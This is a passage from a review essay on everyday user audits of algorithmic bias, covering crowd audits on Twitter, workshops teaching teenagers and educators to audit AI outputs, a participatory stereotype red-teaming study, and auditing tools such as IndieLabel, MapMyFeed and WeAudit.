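| Amplifying: passes on news, threads or instructions | 5% | 31% | 18% | 85% |
| Contextualising: adds social or technical background | 8% | 3% | 1% | 11% |
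| Escalating: reacts with anger, shock or humour | 69% | 13% | 8% | under 1% |

In all four cases the median participant posted one tweet, and in the cropping case only 6% of the 10,160 participants posted more than one. This supports the idea that a group audit can work without much effort from each member. Someone who only posts an angry reply may still help the audit reach a person who can run a test.

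Few people did the thinking that an audit goal requires. The percentages imply about 640 tweets with hypotheses in the cropping case, but fewer than 20 in the other three cases combined. The small counts are rough because the classifier made mistakes. The evidence category is also broad, since it includes many Portrait AI users who were just sharing their portraits.

Some participants also had technical knowledge. Li and colleagues looked at the profiles of the ten people who tweeted most in each case. Seven of the ten in the cropping case had a research or technical background, as did six for ImageNet Roulette, four for the Apple Card and one for Portrait AI. A defender of everyday auditing could fairly say that group effort means a few members have the knowledge so that the others can do without it. But that is a narrower claim than saying the knowledge is unnecessary, and it implies that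 a group without such members is in a weaker position.

Large groups also lose track of what they know. The cropping tweets were spread over 883 conversations, so one user could easily repeat a test that another had run. Shen and colleagues suggest that some participants act as "synthesizers", who collect the hypotheses and findings in one place for others to build on.

Li and colleagues found no clear end goal in any of the four audits. They argue that the audits did not necessarily fail, because user audits can also succeed by raising awareness, expressing anger and building a community. Three of the four led to some intervention. Raising awareness is a reasonable aim, but a campaign can draw attention to a claim that nobody has tested.

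### When a group shares a mistaken explanation

The Apple Card is a clear example of this risk. In November 2019, the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson tweeted that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Other customers, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, reported similar gaps, and many concluded that the algorithm discriminated against women. New York's financial regulator investigated and, about a year and a half later, reported finding no illegal discrimination. It blamed poor management of the card's launch.

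The regulator's finding does not prove that the users were wrong. Lenders can lawfully use criteria that leave women with lower limits on average, and the journalist Liz O'Sullivan argued that the investigation fell well short of the standards of modern algorithm auditors. The tweets could not have settled the matter either, because they were mostly news links and personal stories, and couples with equal limits had nothing to report. Testing was also difficult because a user had to be married and apply for the card, and applying could affect their credit rating.

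Groups can correct themselves, as the Twitter users did with the ties, but only if someone doubts the shared explanation and can test an alternative. Some of the Apple Card users had doubts but no easy way to test them. When everyone in a crowd accepts the same stereotype, nobody has a reason to object, and the mistake goes uncorrected.

DeVos and colleagues ran workshops in which small groups examined a claim before spreading it. Each group wrote a joint report using a template that covered what had happened, what evidence they had, what they still needed and who should receive the report. Members quickly saw who might be harmed. When one group discussed the pictures of canes and wheelchairs, a participant recalled searching for information when a child in the family was diagnosed with autism, and said such pictures could mislead people in that position. Another participant connected invisible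 disabilities with doctors who do not believe women and people of colour about their pain.

The groups were slower to see what evidence they lacked, and because the reports were anonymous, they could not ask the senders for it. DeVos and colleagues suggest letting groups ask the sender follow-up questions and giving them cues about what might be missing. They also warn that a group whose members have similar backgrounds may overlook things, though the members may find it easier to raise new ideas. They did not have individuals write reports alone for comparison, so the workshops cannot show that groups reach better conclusions than individuals.

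### Help from peers and researchers

People who earn money through a platform have a strong reason to combine what they know. In 2019, a group of YouTube creators worked together to show that videos with LGBTQ+ content were losing advertising income. Some collected keywords that seemed to trigger the loss, others tried new examples, and they confirmed or rejected one another's findings. Much of the discussion took place on Twitter and Patreon rather than on YouTube.

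Gig workers have even less information, because each of them sees only their own pay. DeVos and colleagues point to apps that let these workers compare wages and have helped them reveal inequities. To build such an app, however, the group must include or find someone with the skill.

Shen and colleagues warn that outside experts who join a discussion may come to dominate it and weaken users' sense that the audit belongs to them. They want experts to offer guidance, such as saying whether a hypothesis is technically plausible, without directing the work. They leave to later research how much guidance a group can accept before it loses control of the goal.

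### Whose knowledge sets the goal

*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea, which the phrase "lived experience" can suggest, that any member of a community will recognise a harm to it. The study took place in Hawai'i, where public schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. In March 2025, the researchers held four one-hour workshops at two elementary schools on O'ahu with 22 educators, all but one of whom had used AI tools. They showed the educators outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini, asked what concerned them, and had them sketch auditing tools they would want.

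The educators raised five concerns about how AI systems represent Hawai'i:

- Outputs contain errors, such as mixing up two traditional stories about the demigod Māui.
- They give a superficial picture of the culture.
- They tell history from a Western point of view.
- They leave out the islands' diversity. One educator noticed that a picture of a classroom had no white children, though roughly 30% of the school's pupils were white.
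- They treat Hawaiian culture as something from the past.

Several of these could become audit goals, but the educators' knowledge also changed what counted as a suitable comparison. One group explained that a Hawaiian proverb can have several legitimate interpretations. To judge a chatbot's explanation of one, they would first ask who wrote the explanation and who that person's teacher was, whereas an outsider might check it against a reference work. Their proposed tool traces this genealogy of knowledge, which they could not have learned from a test that scored each answer as right or wrong.

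They also had a different purpose, which was to decide whether a particular lesson plan suited their class, or whether to use AI at all. Few of them talked about getting a company to fix its model. To help with their decisions, an audit has to judge one output in time for the lesson, and a statistical pattern may be of little use.

The educators did not all see the same harms. Most participants found a maths puzzle about friends picking pineapples offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawai'i, but some in one workshop saw no bias in it. The members of that workshop also looked at a false image of an *'ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, and said they had never heard of the object. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop rejected the image at once and said that new arrivals from the mainland "would just use it without thinking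 twice".

A majority vote could therefore give the wrong answer, even among local teachers. Zhao and colleagues propose that newcomers start with simpler tasks and take on more as they earn trust, while people with closer ties to the culture have more say in contested cases. They add that this should not leave marginalised members with all the work. The educators disagreed about who should run such a system. One workshop favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to let each school decide. The participants were volunteers who reacted to examples the researchers had chosen, and they designed tools but did not carry out an audit. The study is therefore evidence of what they value, but it does not measure how much harm they would find.

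In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to red-team a chatbot, which means deliberately trying to make it produce harmful output so that its makers can fix the weakness. The participants had studied at universities outside the Seoul area, whose graduates are commonly stereotyped in South Korea as less able. Each had a 20-minute introduction and then 45 minutes to test the chatbot for this stereotype, with optional templates to help. They completed psychological questionnaires before and after, and an interview at the end.

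The participants made 82 attempts and judged that 52 of them had produced harmful output. Many struggled at first and improved quickly after their first success. Participants chose situations they had lived through, heard about or feared. For example, a private tutor looked at how parents choose tutors, after older students had said that families in one area wanted only graduates of prestigious universities. An outsider might not have known to look at this.

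These results show that people without AI expertise can use their experience to direct a test, but they do not show that experience is enough without help. The participants had training, templates and a task that named the stereotype, whereas users testing WeAudit seldom drew on their own experience without being prompted. Kim and colleagues also had no comparison group from prestigious universities, and the participants rated their own success.

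The work sharply increased participants' distress and negative emotion (Cohen's *d*, a standardised measure of change, was about 1 for each, which is conventionally large). Participants also became more conscious of being stereotyped (*d* = 0.71) and thought less well of their group's standing (*d* = 0.47). Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One described a pounding heart and found themselves accepting the chatbot's insults instead of disputing them. The researchers had already excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so an open call to users without this screening could do more harm.

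Kim and colleagues had no control group, so they cannot separate the effect of the chatbot's replies from that of spending 45 minutes thinking about discrimination. Participants completed the questionnaires straight after the task, so the results do not show how long the effects lasted. The participants' self-esteem as individuals did not change significantly on average, and 14 of them said they would have liked more time. In the interviews, participants said that protecting others from such output gave them a sense of agency. But those who reported putting in more effort tended to show a larger drop in self-esteem (*r* = −.58), which suggests that the most committed auditors may most need protection.

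## The view that users should be taught before they set goals

To write an audit goal, a user has to name a behaviour and the people it harms. Someone who thinks factual errors are the only way AI systems go wrong will check facts, and may scroll through a page of images of white, female secretaries without seeing anything to report. People who want users to be taught before they set goals argue that such a user lacks the concept of a system treating whole groups of people unfairly, and that a short lesson can teach it.

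Research on teenagers gives this argument some support. *Learning AI Auditing* (Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which teenagers assumed that AI systems had no bias, or approved of bias that improved their own experience. Others knew that technology could do harm but did not use the word "bias" for it.

The argument is weaker when users already know the concept from their own lives. Zhao and colleagues explained auditing to the educators in Hawai'i only after asking what worried them about AI, so the educators did not need the explanation to start raising concerns. Teaching therefore seems most useful for harms that users have neither suffered nor seen others suffer.

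### What changed after a 15-minute lesson

The most direct evidence comes from *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, in which Jaemarie Solyst and colleagues held two-hour workshops with 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17, 15 of them girls. They split the participants into two groups by availability. Each session opened with a discussion of what AI is and whether it can be wrong or do harm. The teenagers mentioned invented answers, cheating, lost jobs and misinformation, but only one brought up bias.

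The researchers then asked participants to "break" three systems: the image generator DeepAI, Google Images, and Google's search bar suggestions. Breaking a system meant getting an output that the participant thought was incorrect, disagreed with, or believed could harm people. Participants wrote down each input, the output, and whether they had succeeded.

The researchers then gave a 15-minute lesson on AI fairness. They defined bias and harmful bias, showed examples, and had small groups discuss how biased AI can harm people and whether all bias is bad. Afterward, the participants tried to break the same three systems again, with about half as much time.

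Solyst and colleagues sorted the prompts by subject. They published percentages, from which the counts in brackets follow.

| Subject of the prompt | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, such as race, gender or occupation | 11.4% (13) | 48.4% (31) |
| Controversial topics | 28.9% (33) | 14.1% (9) |
| Creative scenarios | 20.2% (23) | 14.1% (9) |
| Fact checks | 16.7% (19) | 4.7% (3) |
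| Open-ended exploration | 12.3% (14) | 10.9% (7) |
| Trends among teenagers | 10.5% (12) | 7.8% (5) |

Harmful bias rose from 34.5% to 69.7% of the problems participants identified, while misinformation fell from 40.0% to 22.7% and technical limitations, such as garbled text in a picture, fell from 21.8% to 6.1%. Both groups moved in the same direction. Identity-related prompts rose from none to 36% in one group and from 23% to 68% in the other.

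The shift is large, but the study had no control group, so it is hard to say how much of it the lesson caused. People often try something different on a second attempt. The participants had also compared their discoveries after the first round, which could have given them new ideas. The workshops took place in the week before a US presidential election, and some teenagers may have run out of political prompts. Having heard a talk about bias before being told to repeat the task, the participants could also guess what the researchers hoped to see.

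The number of identity-related prompts more than doubled in the second round, even though halving the time should have roughly halved every count, so the shorter round doesn't explain the increase. Open-ended prompts and prompts about trends fell about as much as the lost time would predict. Fact checks and prompts about controversial topics fell much further, so the new interest in identity mostly displaced these.

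The prompts also came from only 17 people, who talked to one another. When one participant asked the image generator for the "future president" and got a particular candidate, others tried election prompts too. The 178 prompts therefore represent far fewer than 178 separate decisions. Solyst and colleagues acknowledge that a study of this size and design cannot show statistically what each kind of teaching contributed.

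Most participants had some background in computing, partly because the researchers recruited through after-school science and technology programmes. The paper puts the number at 15 of the 17, but its list of participants shows 14, two of whom mentioned no experience beyond using chatbots. Several participants had taken courses in programming or AI. The lesson may work differently for people who know little about algorithms, who need it most if the argument for teaching is right.

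The results suggest that the teenagers already had some concept of bias before the lesson. At that point, about a third of the problems they identified were harmful biases, though only about a ninth of their prompts concerned identity. They seem to have noticed bias more often than they looked for it. If so, the lesson affected their choice of what to test more than their ability to recognise bias.

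### A skill or a target

The lesson may have told the participants what to find rather than taught them to audit. Its examples were pictures of "a wedding" from an image generator, an image search for "secretary" that returned mostly white women, and the search bar's suggestions after "why are asian". Afterwards, one participant typed "why are African countries" into a system, another typed "why are Russians so" into the search bar, and a third searched for pictures of "engineers". These prompts are similar to the examples, as we would expect if the participants had anchored on them.

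Other prompts went beyond the lesson's examples, which did not include transgender people. One participant asked for a picture of a "transgender woman" and expected stereotypes about transgender women. She did not find them, but she noticed a different bias when the generator produced someone she described as "aryan". Her choice of a new subject and her willingness to drop her original suspicion look more like using a concept than copying an example.

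In the last part of the workshop, participants compared pairs of generated pictures in a prototype auditing tool and wrote reports. All 20 reports concerned identity, but the researchers had introduced the tool with examples such as "boy with a bow" and "girl with a bow". Solyst and colleagues say that identity-related harms are not necessarily more important than others, and warn that their support may have given participants "a narrow focus".

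A narrow focus has a drawback, because some of the teenagers' best discoveries drew on knowledge that had nothing to do with identity. A participant who crocheted saw that a generated garment had no recognisable stitches. Another knew enough about sharks to see that the generator had drawn the wrong species. Several tested slang that few adults would have known. A lesson that steers such people towards race and gender may lead them to report more of the problems that experts already look for.

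If the lesson had taught a skill, participants should have tested the systems better, by making more fair comparisons, repeating their prompts, or saying in advance what would prove them wrong. Solyst and colleagues observed more developed hypotheses, but they did not count how often participants did any of these things, and the lesson did not cover them. The researchers agreed with all 32 log entries in which a participant claimed to have broken a system, and found harm in 19 of the 20 reports. The participants therefore raised few false alarms, at least in the judgement of the people who had taught them.

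Research on spotting fake pictures offers a way to tell the two possibilities apart. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which two kinds of training improved people's accuracy on computer-generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered their accuracy on real faces by 5 points. The trainees had learned something about fakes, but they had also become more likely to call any face fake. The researchers would have missed the second effect if they had tested the trainees only on fakes.

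An auditing study could use this design by mixing in outputs that independent judges consider fair, to see whether taught users also object to those. It could also vary the examples in the lesson. If examples of medical misinformation led to more prompts about medicine, and examples about secretaries led to more prompts about occupations, the examples would be determining much of what users chose to audit.

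### Five steps for a longer course

A longer course can teach method as well as a concept. In *Learning About Algorithm Auditing in Five Steps* (2025), Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues propose a sequence based on how experts and users conduct audits:

1. Develop a hypothesis about the system's behaviour.
2. Put together a systematic, thorough and thoughtful set of inputs to test it.
3. Run the tests and record the outputs.
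4. Analyse the results, for example by calculating percentages.
5. Report them to people who can use them.

The sequence grew out of three rounds of workshops at a science centre in the north-eastern United States. In the first, the researchers asked teenagers to find moments when TikTok filters did not work as expected, much as users do on their own. Some of the teenagers' hypotheses were ad hoc, and they often collected data unsystematically. In the second round, the researchers explained the steps to a new group. In the third, they gave that same group more time and help, including a grid for sorting test pictures by two characteristics, such as hair length and gender. They also asked the group to test at least 30 pictures, compared with the roughly five it had tested in the second round.

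This progression suggests that instruction makes tests more systematic, but the groups also differed in age, experience and available time. The paper's detailed example is a pair of 14- and 15-year-olds, called Ishmael and Ziyi, whom the researchers chose because their work was the most promising. They audited a filter that other participants had designed to give people red hair and red clothes. After playing with it for a few minutes, they suspected that it also made everyone look female, and all 33 of their test pictures supported this. They reported that the people in the original pictures were 60% male, 30% female and 30% non-binary, which adds up to 120%.

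The steps help least with starting an audit. The researchers supported the first step by showing examples of hypotheses, demonstrating how to write one, and allowing time for play. A hypothesis is also not a full audit goal, because it need not state whom the behaviour harms or what result would count as evidence.

### How 14 teenagers chose what to audit

The third round of workshops took 28 hours over two weeks. In the second week, the 14 teenagers audited Effect House, the software for creating TikTok filters. A designer types a text prompt, and TikTok's image model redraws a person's photo to match it. The teenagers had already audited an anime filter in the spring and one another's filters the week before, so the researchers gave them little further instruction.

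To find a hypothesis, small groups tried prompts and photos and noted anything they might want to investigate. Many of their observations had nothing to do with social bias. One participant found that a picture of a dog came out as a cat, and another that the model failed on photos of people upside down. Two others, who had not set out to study race, were looking at eye colour when they noticed that light-skinned people's eyes often turned green, while Black people's eyes turned brown or black.

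Two boys, Ishmael and Kayden, did set out to study it. They saw that a scuba-diving filter gave people tanned skin and blonde hair. Kayden then tried the prompt "basketball player" on a range of faces, and all of them came out Black and bearded. When he used "tennis player" on a photo of a Black woman, the model made her white. He had already made a fair comparison by changing the prompt and keeping the photo the same.

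After the groups had shared their ideas, the lead facilitator combined several of them into a hypothesis: the model reinforces gender and race stereotypes about different occupations. The teenagers agreed to test it. Morales-Navarro and colleagues write that the participants chose occupations without explicit direction from the researchers. The observations behind the hypothesis came from the teenagers, but an adult selected and worded the final goal. Occupations are also a common subject of expert audits, including one led by a member of the research team. The workshop therefore shows that teenagers can contribute ideas for a goal, but not that they can settle on one without help.

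They had more freedom to choose which occupations to test. One boy, Kalem, suggested "chef" because chefs are usually white and European, and Ishmael objected that this was "just racism". Kalem explained that they were supposed to find stereotypes and check whether the system followed them. The two boys were working out how to state a stereotype without endorsing it, which a person must be able to do to audit for one. The final list included nail technicians, rappers and 7-Eleven workers. Ziyi, whose mother was a nail technician, was not surprised when the model made everyone with that job look feminine.

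The group combined 25 occupations with four sentence patterns, such as "a tired [occupation]", and tried each of the 100 prompts on 12 photos that the researchers had provided, for 1,200 tests. The teenagers could compare each new picture with the original, so they avoided the hardest part of writing an audit goal, which is finding a comparison. Few systems make this so easy; a chatbot's answer about a nurse, for example, has no earlier version to compare it with.

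Deciding what to count was harder. When one group wanted to record whether people looked older, a participant pointed out that "what 'older' means is kind of subjective", and the group counted wrinkles and grey hair instead. The researchers had similar trouble coding the same pictures. At first, they agreed on only about half of their judgements about skin tone and exaggerated gender, and they had to replace both categories.

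Five of the six groups reported changes in age, which the hypothesis had not mentioned. These were also the most common changes in the researchers' own count. The model altered signs of age in 46.75% of pictures, usually by adding wrinkles, but changed a person's apparent race in 13%. Morales-Navarro and colleagues knew of no other image audit that had examined age. Only two groups reported anything about race, although it was part of the agreed goal. The teenagers still noticed things outside the goal, perhaps because the facilitators let them explore throughout.

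The two analyses mostly agreed. The teenagers found that 91.7% of pictures for "carpenter" showed men, and the researchers found 94%. The gap was larger for "priest", where the teenagers found 100% and the researchers 83%. The comparison shows that the teenagers could count and interpret the results reasonably well, but not whether they had chosen a good goal, because both analyses used the same pictures.

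The teenagers also analysed only 13 of the 25 occupations. Ziyi and Kalem reported picking those with "the most physical change", which makes the model look more biased than it is across all the jobs tested. In the full set, 55% of the people in the output pictures looked masculine, compared with half in the originals. They could have avoided this problem by choosing the occupations before looking at any results, a rule that a course could teach.

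The curriculum that grew out of this research also starts with bias. In November 2025, the University of Pennsylvania's education school (Penn GSE, 2025) released four lessons called "AI Auditing for High School". The first lesson introduces algorithmic bias, before students carry out audits. Yasmin Kafai, who helped to develop the curriculum, told Penn GSE that students need no programming or technical skills and "just need to be systematic and rigorous". On this account, users can be taught first without being taught how algorithms work.

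### Who should have to learn

Even if teaching is effective, it makes more work for people who did not build the system and may already be suffering from it. In *Community-led AI Audits*, Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum object that end-user audits and companies' bounty challenges (open contests to find faults) mostly "transfer the onus" of auditing to individual users. These users may lack the technical knowledge to build a case, and the communities most at risk may have had little access to digital technology.

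Galdon-Clavell and colleagues work with the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms with civil society groups. They found that even experienced campaigners were often unfamiliar with AI, which made it harder for them to describe and challenge its effects. People who want to teach users first see much the same problem, but Galdon-Clavell and colleagues propose bringing in an expert instead. In a community-led audit, auditors and community members choose the system together, discuss what harm it might do, and agree on the research questions. The auditors contribute technical methods, while the community knows how the system behaves from day to day and whom to ask for data. In highly technical audits, such as code audits, community members only advise and observe.

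Under this arrangement, people can shape an audit goal without taking a course first, though they may learn a lot along the way. But each community needs an expert who has time for it, while one set of lessons can reach many schools. Eticas carries out such audits, so it has an interest in recommending them.

Defenders of teaching reply that participants benefit from the effort. In the five-step paper, Morales-Navarro and colleagues say that the aim is for young people to understand auditing as a method, and that their audits need not be like those of experts. One participant in the Effect House workshop wanted to tell other teenagers about the results because someone who does not know that a problem is systematic may wonder, "Why is it doing this to me?" Learning that a filter changes many people's faces in the same way could reassure a person that nothing is wrong with their own.

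This reply is persuasive for a school course but less so when a company uses the results. Solyst and colleagues paid their participants $10 an hour, and they warn that auditing could exploit young people if nobody values or pays for their contributions. When asked who should handle the reports, participants most often said the companies that make AI should use them to fix it. One participant doubted that companies would bother, because "they just want money".

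Auditing can be emotionally hard even for people who gain something from it, as Kim and colleagues found with the Korean graduates. In Solyst and colleagues' workshop, the teenagers laughed together while trying to break the systems. When they used the auditing tool, which focused on identity, they worked more on their own, and disgust was one of the two emotions they reported most. Teaching people to look for harm to their own group may make auditing both more focused and less pleasant.

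### Adults and lasting effects

The case for teaching depends heavily on studies of teenagers, many of whom had volunteered for science programmes. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest experiment on adults. The researchers randomly assigned 605 adults in the United States to an interactive online tutorial, the same material as a plain document, or no tutorial. The material covered fairness, diversity, language models and the assumptions built into datasets. Before and afterwards, participants identified the main problem and chose a remedy in multiple-choice questions about realistic cases, such as software that ranks job applicants.

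People who took the interactive tutorial on datasets raised their average score from 0.53 to 0.67 out of 1, but people with no tutorial on that topic also improved, from 0.46 to 0.58. Across all topics, after adjustment for earlier scores, people without a tutorial scored only 0.04 lower than those with the interactive one (*p* = .127), a difference that chance could explain. Without a comparison group, the researchers might have credited the tutorial with the whole gain on datasets, which is why the lack of a control group in Solyst and colleagues' study matters.

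The short tutorials seemed to help people apply what they had learned to new topics. On questions about topics they had not studied, participants without a tutorial scored 0.14 lower than those who had used the interactive version (*p* = .001), even after adjustment for how well they did on their own topic. The plain document did about as well as the interactive tutorial, so the advantage may not depend on letting people experiment. However, the questions described a problem and offered a choice of answers, so participants did not have to find a harm or decide how to test for it.

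Other evidence about adults is weaker. *We Are AI* (2025) describes a course on responsible AI for people without technical training, taught to two groups in 2023. All 30 participants who completed surveys before and after the course reported at least a moderate improvement in their understanding, but these were self-ratings rather than test scores.

Nobody in this research has taught people to audit and then checked, weeks later, whether they still set better goals. There are only hints that teaching has a lasting effect. *Investigating Girls' Perspectives and Knowledge Gaps on Ethics and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found in follow-up interviews that some middle-school girls had more complex ideas about AI after a workshop of less than three hours. The one teenager who mentioned bias at the start of Solyst and colleagues' workshop was recalling a specific example, biased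 pictures of "CEOs" that the same team had shown in another programme more than six months earlier.

Research on misinformation suggests that the effects of teaching may fade. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes teaching AI literacy in the way that psychologists "inoculate" people against misleading claims, by exposing them to weakened versions. It cites a 2010 review by Banas and Rains as finding that this protection weakens after about 13 days without a reminder. The paper calls for a trial in which researchers randomly assign people to different kinds of teaching or none, then observe what they do with AI after a delay. To study auditing, the researchers would also have to judge the goals people set.

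## The view that guidance belongs in the auditing tool

A person may forget even an effective lesson on bias by the time a feed or an image generator does something odd, but guidance built into an auditing tool is available at that point. Wu and Xian add that everyday audits are hard to prepare for. People start them spontaneously, return to them now and then, and sometimes pursue several at once, often while using the product for something else. Some problems emerge only over weeks. These users need reminders and a record of what they have already seen, which no course can provide in advance.

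Another argument is that software can reduce the work of an audit in a way that teaching cannot. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) says that auditing a whole system normally means labelling thousands of its outputs. *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, by Lam, Pan and colleagues, says that users often lack the computing skills, time and resources to investigate a system, and that users' discoveries remain "far too rare". The article was launching a tool, but its claim is still hard to reconcile with the idea that groups of users manage well enough on their own.

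A system can let users report problems without guiding them. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* describes several systems that mainly collect reports. On the research platform Dynabench, users write test inputs, flag bad outputs and can add a short comment. Google's AI Test Kitchen let people try its chatbots and report problematic behaviour, and OpenAI ran a feedback contest for ChatGPT. In each case, users had to set their own goal or work without one.

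IndieLabel, MapMyFeed, WeAudit and Vipera offer more help, but with different parts of an audit goal.

| Part of the goal | IndieLabel | MapMyFeed (a design) | WeAudit | Vipera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | One toxicity detector | The user's own feed | Generative AI | An image generator |
| Behaviour | Topics on which the system and the user disagree | Questions about relevance and how the feed works | Paired outputs and worked examples | Suggested features to check |
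| Comparison | The user's own predicted ratings | "What if" questions and other users' results | Outputs side by side | The same features in pictures from another prompt |
| People affected | Left to the user's notes | Left largely to the user | Prompts to reflect | Left to the user |
| Evidence | A chart of disagreements and chosen examples | A browser record and a dashboard | A structured report that others can discuss | Counts across all the pictures |

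All four supply a comparison, which is usually the hardest part for a user to choose. They give less help with the people affected, and users can see a count without first deciding what count would be evidence of a problem. The designers have also largely chosen which system to audit, so someone who suspects a problem in a different product gets no help. Someone who notices a problem during ordinary use has to know that a tool exists and go to it. Only MapMyFeed would run in the browser, where the suspicion arises.

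### Measuring a system against the user's own judgement

IndieLabel is a web application for auditing Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. Publishers such as *The New York Times* and *El País* use Perspective, and a high score may send a comment to a human reviewer or lead to its automatic rejection. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the steps of an audit:

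1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the boundary between toxic and non-toxic.
2. In about 30 seconds, the software trains a model to predict how this user would rate thousands of other comments.
3. The user picks a topic from a menu or creates one by listing words.
4. A chart shows where Perspective's scores for that topic agree with the user's predicted ratings and where they differ.
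5. The user reads individual comments, selects examples, adds notes on why each is or is not toxic, and produces a report for the developers.

The predictions come from collaborative filtering, a technique that streaming services also use to recommend films. Toxicity detectors learn from comments that many people have rated. Lam and colleagues use these people's separate ratings rather than the averages, so the software can give more weight to raters whose judgements resemble the user's. In a simple version of the technique, the predicted rating of comment *c* by user *u* is

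*r̂*(*u*, *c*) = Σ *w*(*u*, *v*) *r*(*v*, *c*) / Σ *w*(*u*, *v*),

where *r*(*v*, *c*) is the rating that an earlier rater *v* gave the comment, *w*(*u*, *v*) measures how closely that rater tends to agree with the user, and the sums cover everyone who rated the comment. If a rater with a weight of 0.8 gave the comment 4 and another with a weight of 0.2 gave it 1, the prediction is 3.4.

Subtracting the prediction from Perspective's score gives the disagreement, once both are on the same scale. A large positive difference suggests that Perspective flags something the user would accept, and a large negative one suggests that it lets through something the user finds toxic.

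In most evaluations of software like this, the developers decide the right answers and check the model against them. With IndieLabel, the user's opinion is the standard. Users only need opinions about 20 comments to see how Perspective performs on a whole topic by that standard. They do not have to understand how Perspective works or work out what a fair toxicity detector would do in general. The participants in the diary study by DeVos and colleagues had no such overview, and sometimes drew conclusions from one or two pictures.

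The drawback is that the standard belongs to one person. When participants in the IndieLabel study examined a slur for people with an intellectual disability, some objected to it only as an insult aimed at another person, while others wanted it gone from their community, so Perspective could not have satisfied both. One user's report therefore shows that the system departs from that user's view. To show that it fails a group, several members would have to report the same disagreement, or the user would have to explain why their view should prevail. Michelle Lam, who led the work, told Stanford HAI that developers need to understand such differences and then decide explicitly whose standards the system should follow.

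The predictions also introduce errors. Suppose a topic contains 1,000 comments and the user disagrees with Perspective about 50 of them. If the model finds all 50 but also wrongly predicts a disagreement on 10% of the other 950, the chart will show 145 disagreements, 95 of them wrong. A user who reads the comments before reporting them can catch these mistakes, but one who looks only at the chart will overestimate how often they disagree with Perspective. Lam's team showed that 20 ratings were enough to train the model, but its predictions may be less reliable for people whose views few of the original raters shared, who are often the people end-user audits hope to involve.

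Seventeen people without technical training tested IndieLabel, each taking about half an hour to audit several topics. Because experts had already audited Perspective, Lam and colleagues could check the participants' findings against known problems. Researchers had previously found, for example, that Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to text that mentioned racial or gender identities or used phrases associated with African American English. The participants found similar problems without being told about them. They also found that Perspective missed veiled hate that reinforces stigma, and that it flagged slurs reclaimed by marginalised communities and discussion of sensitive subjects such as sexual assault. These problems had received little attention. Participants chose these topics based on their own and their communities' experiences.

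This is good evidence that non-experts can carry out a large audit with this kind of help. It is weaker evidence of how much the help contributed, because nobody audited Perspective without IndieLabel for comparison. If the menu included topics that experts had already investigated, that may partly explain the overlap with the experts' findings.

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit organisation, has released a public version of IndieLabel whose reports go into its database of AI failures. Stanford HAI suggests the method could also be applied to feed-ranking algorithms and software that rates job applicants, but someone would have to rebuild the tool around each model and obtain suitable data. A company could supply the data and act on the reports before releasing a product. Without the company's cooperation, an outside group would have to find a dataset and rely on public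 pressure to get anything changed.

### Questions about a personal feed

MapMyFeed is Wu and Xian's proposal for auditing social media recommendations. The first of its three parts is a set of semi-structured prompts that help the user set a goal. Some prompts are about relevance, meaning how well the recommendations fit the user. Others are "what if" questions about how the feed might change if some feature were different. The rest are about how the system works, and lead the user to form a first hypothesis. After that, users explore as they like.

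A user might feel that an app shows them too many dieting videos. The relevance prompts might lead them to count how many of the next 50 videos are about dieting and how many of those they wanted. A "what if" prompt might suggest that they stop liking fitness posts for a week. When asked how the feed works, they might guess that it responds to how long they watch, and decide to scroll past dieting videos at once. These prompts would turn a vague complaint into something the user could test, but none of them requires the user to say who else might be harmed. The user could follow them all and end up with a better feed but no finding about how the system treats other people.

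The second part is a browser extension that records what the user sees, clicks, likes, saves, shares and follows. A live dashboard summarises the audit, reminds the user of the goal, and compares their results with other users' pooled results. The extension's records would preserve much of the context that the diary reports lacked, such as what a person had been watching before the feed changed. MapMyFeed would also include educational material about recommendation algorithms, so teaching would continue within the audit.

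Wu and Xian do not want the tool to discard isolated reports as noise, because such reports may be the only sign of harm to a small group. But they also say that the dashboard's reports will leave out noise to keep the results accurate. They do not explain how the software would distinguish a rare harm from a coincidence.

The 2024 paper proposes a design and reports no user tests. Wu and Xian planned laboratory experiments, interviews and long-term field studies, but no results seem to have appeared since. For now, MapMyFeed presents an argument about what users need, without evidence that prompts meet that need.

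A single account also limits how well users can answer "what if" questions about their own age or gender. *Why am I seeing this* (2024) describes a tool that may get around this limit by using language models to simulate people in detail, including their weekly schedules and browsing histories. A user can then change one personal attribute and examine the effect on the recommended content. Simulation is quicker than recruiting many real users, but its results show what a platform recommends to invented people. They apply to the user only as far as the invented history resembles the user's own.

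### From paired outputs to a shared report

WeAudit, which Deng and colleagues (2025) designed for generative AI, gives more attention to what users know from their own lives. Before building it, they studied 11 users and seven practitioners. Nearly all of the users drew on their own experience only when the researchers told them to, which casts doubt on the expectation that lived experience will guide an audit by itself. The users may have had relevant knowledge but not thought the task called for it. If so, a well-timed question could have been enough, without any teaching.

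WeAudit supports three activities, and users can move back and forth between them. Users investigate by placing outputs side by side. Someone who sees pictures of "a lawyer" next to pictures of "a cleaner" may notice a difference in age, sex or skin colour that they might miss in the lawyer pictures alone. The prototype that Solyst and colleagues gave teenagers also used pairs of pictures. Users deliberate by looking at worked examples of audits, answering prompts that encourage them to reflect, and considering what other people have found. They report by filling in a structured form, and others can then discuss the finding and try to verify it.

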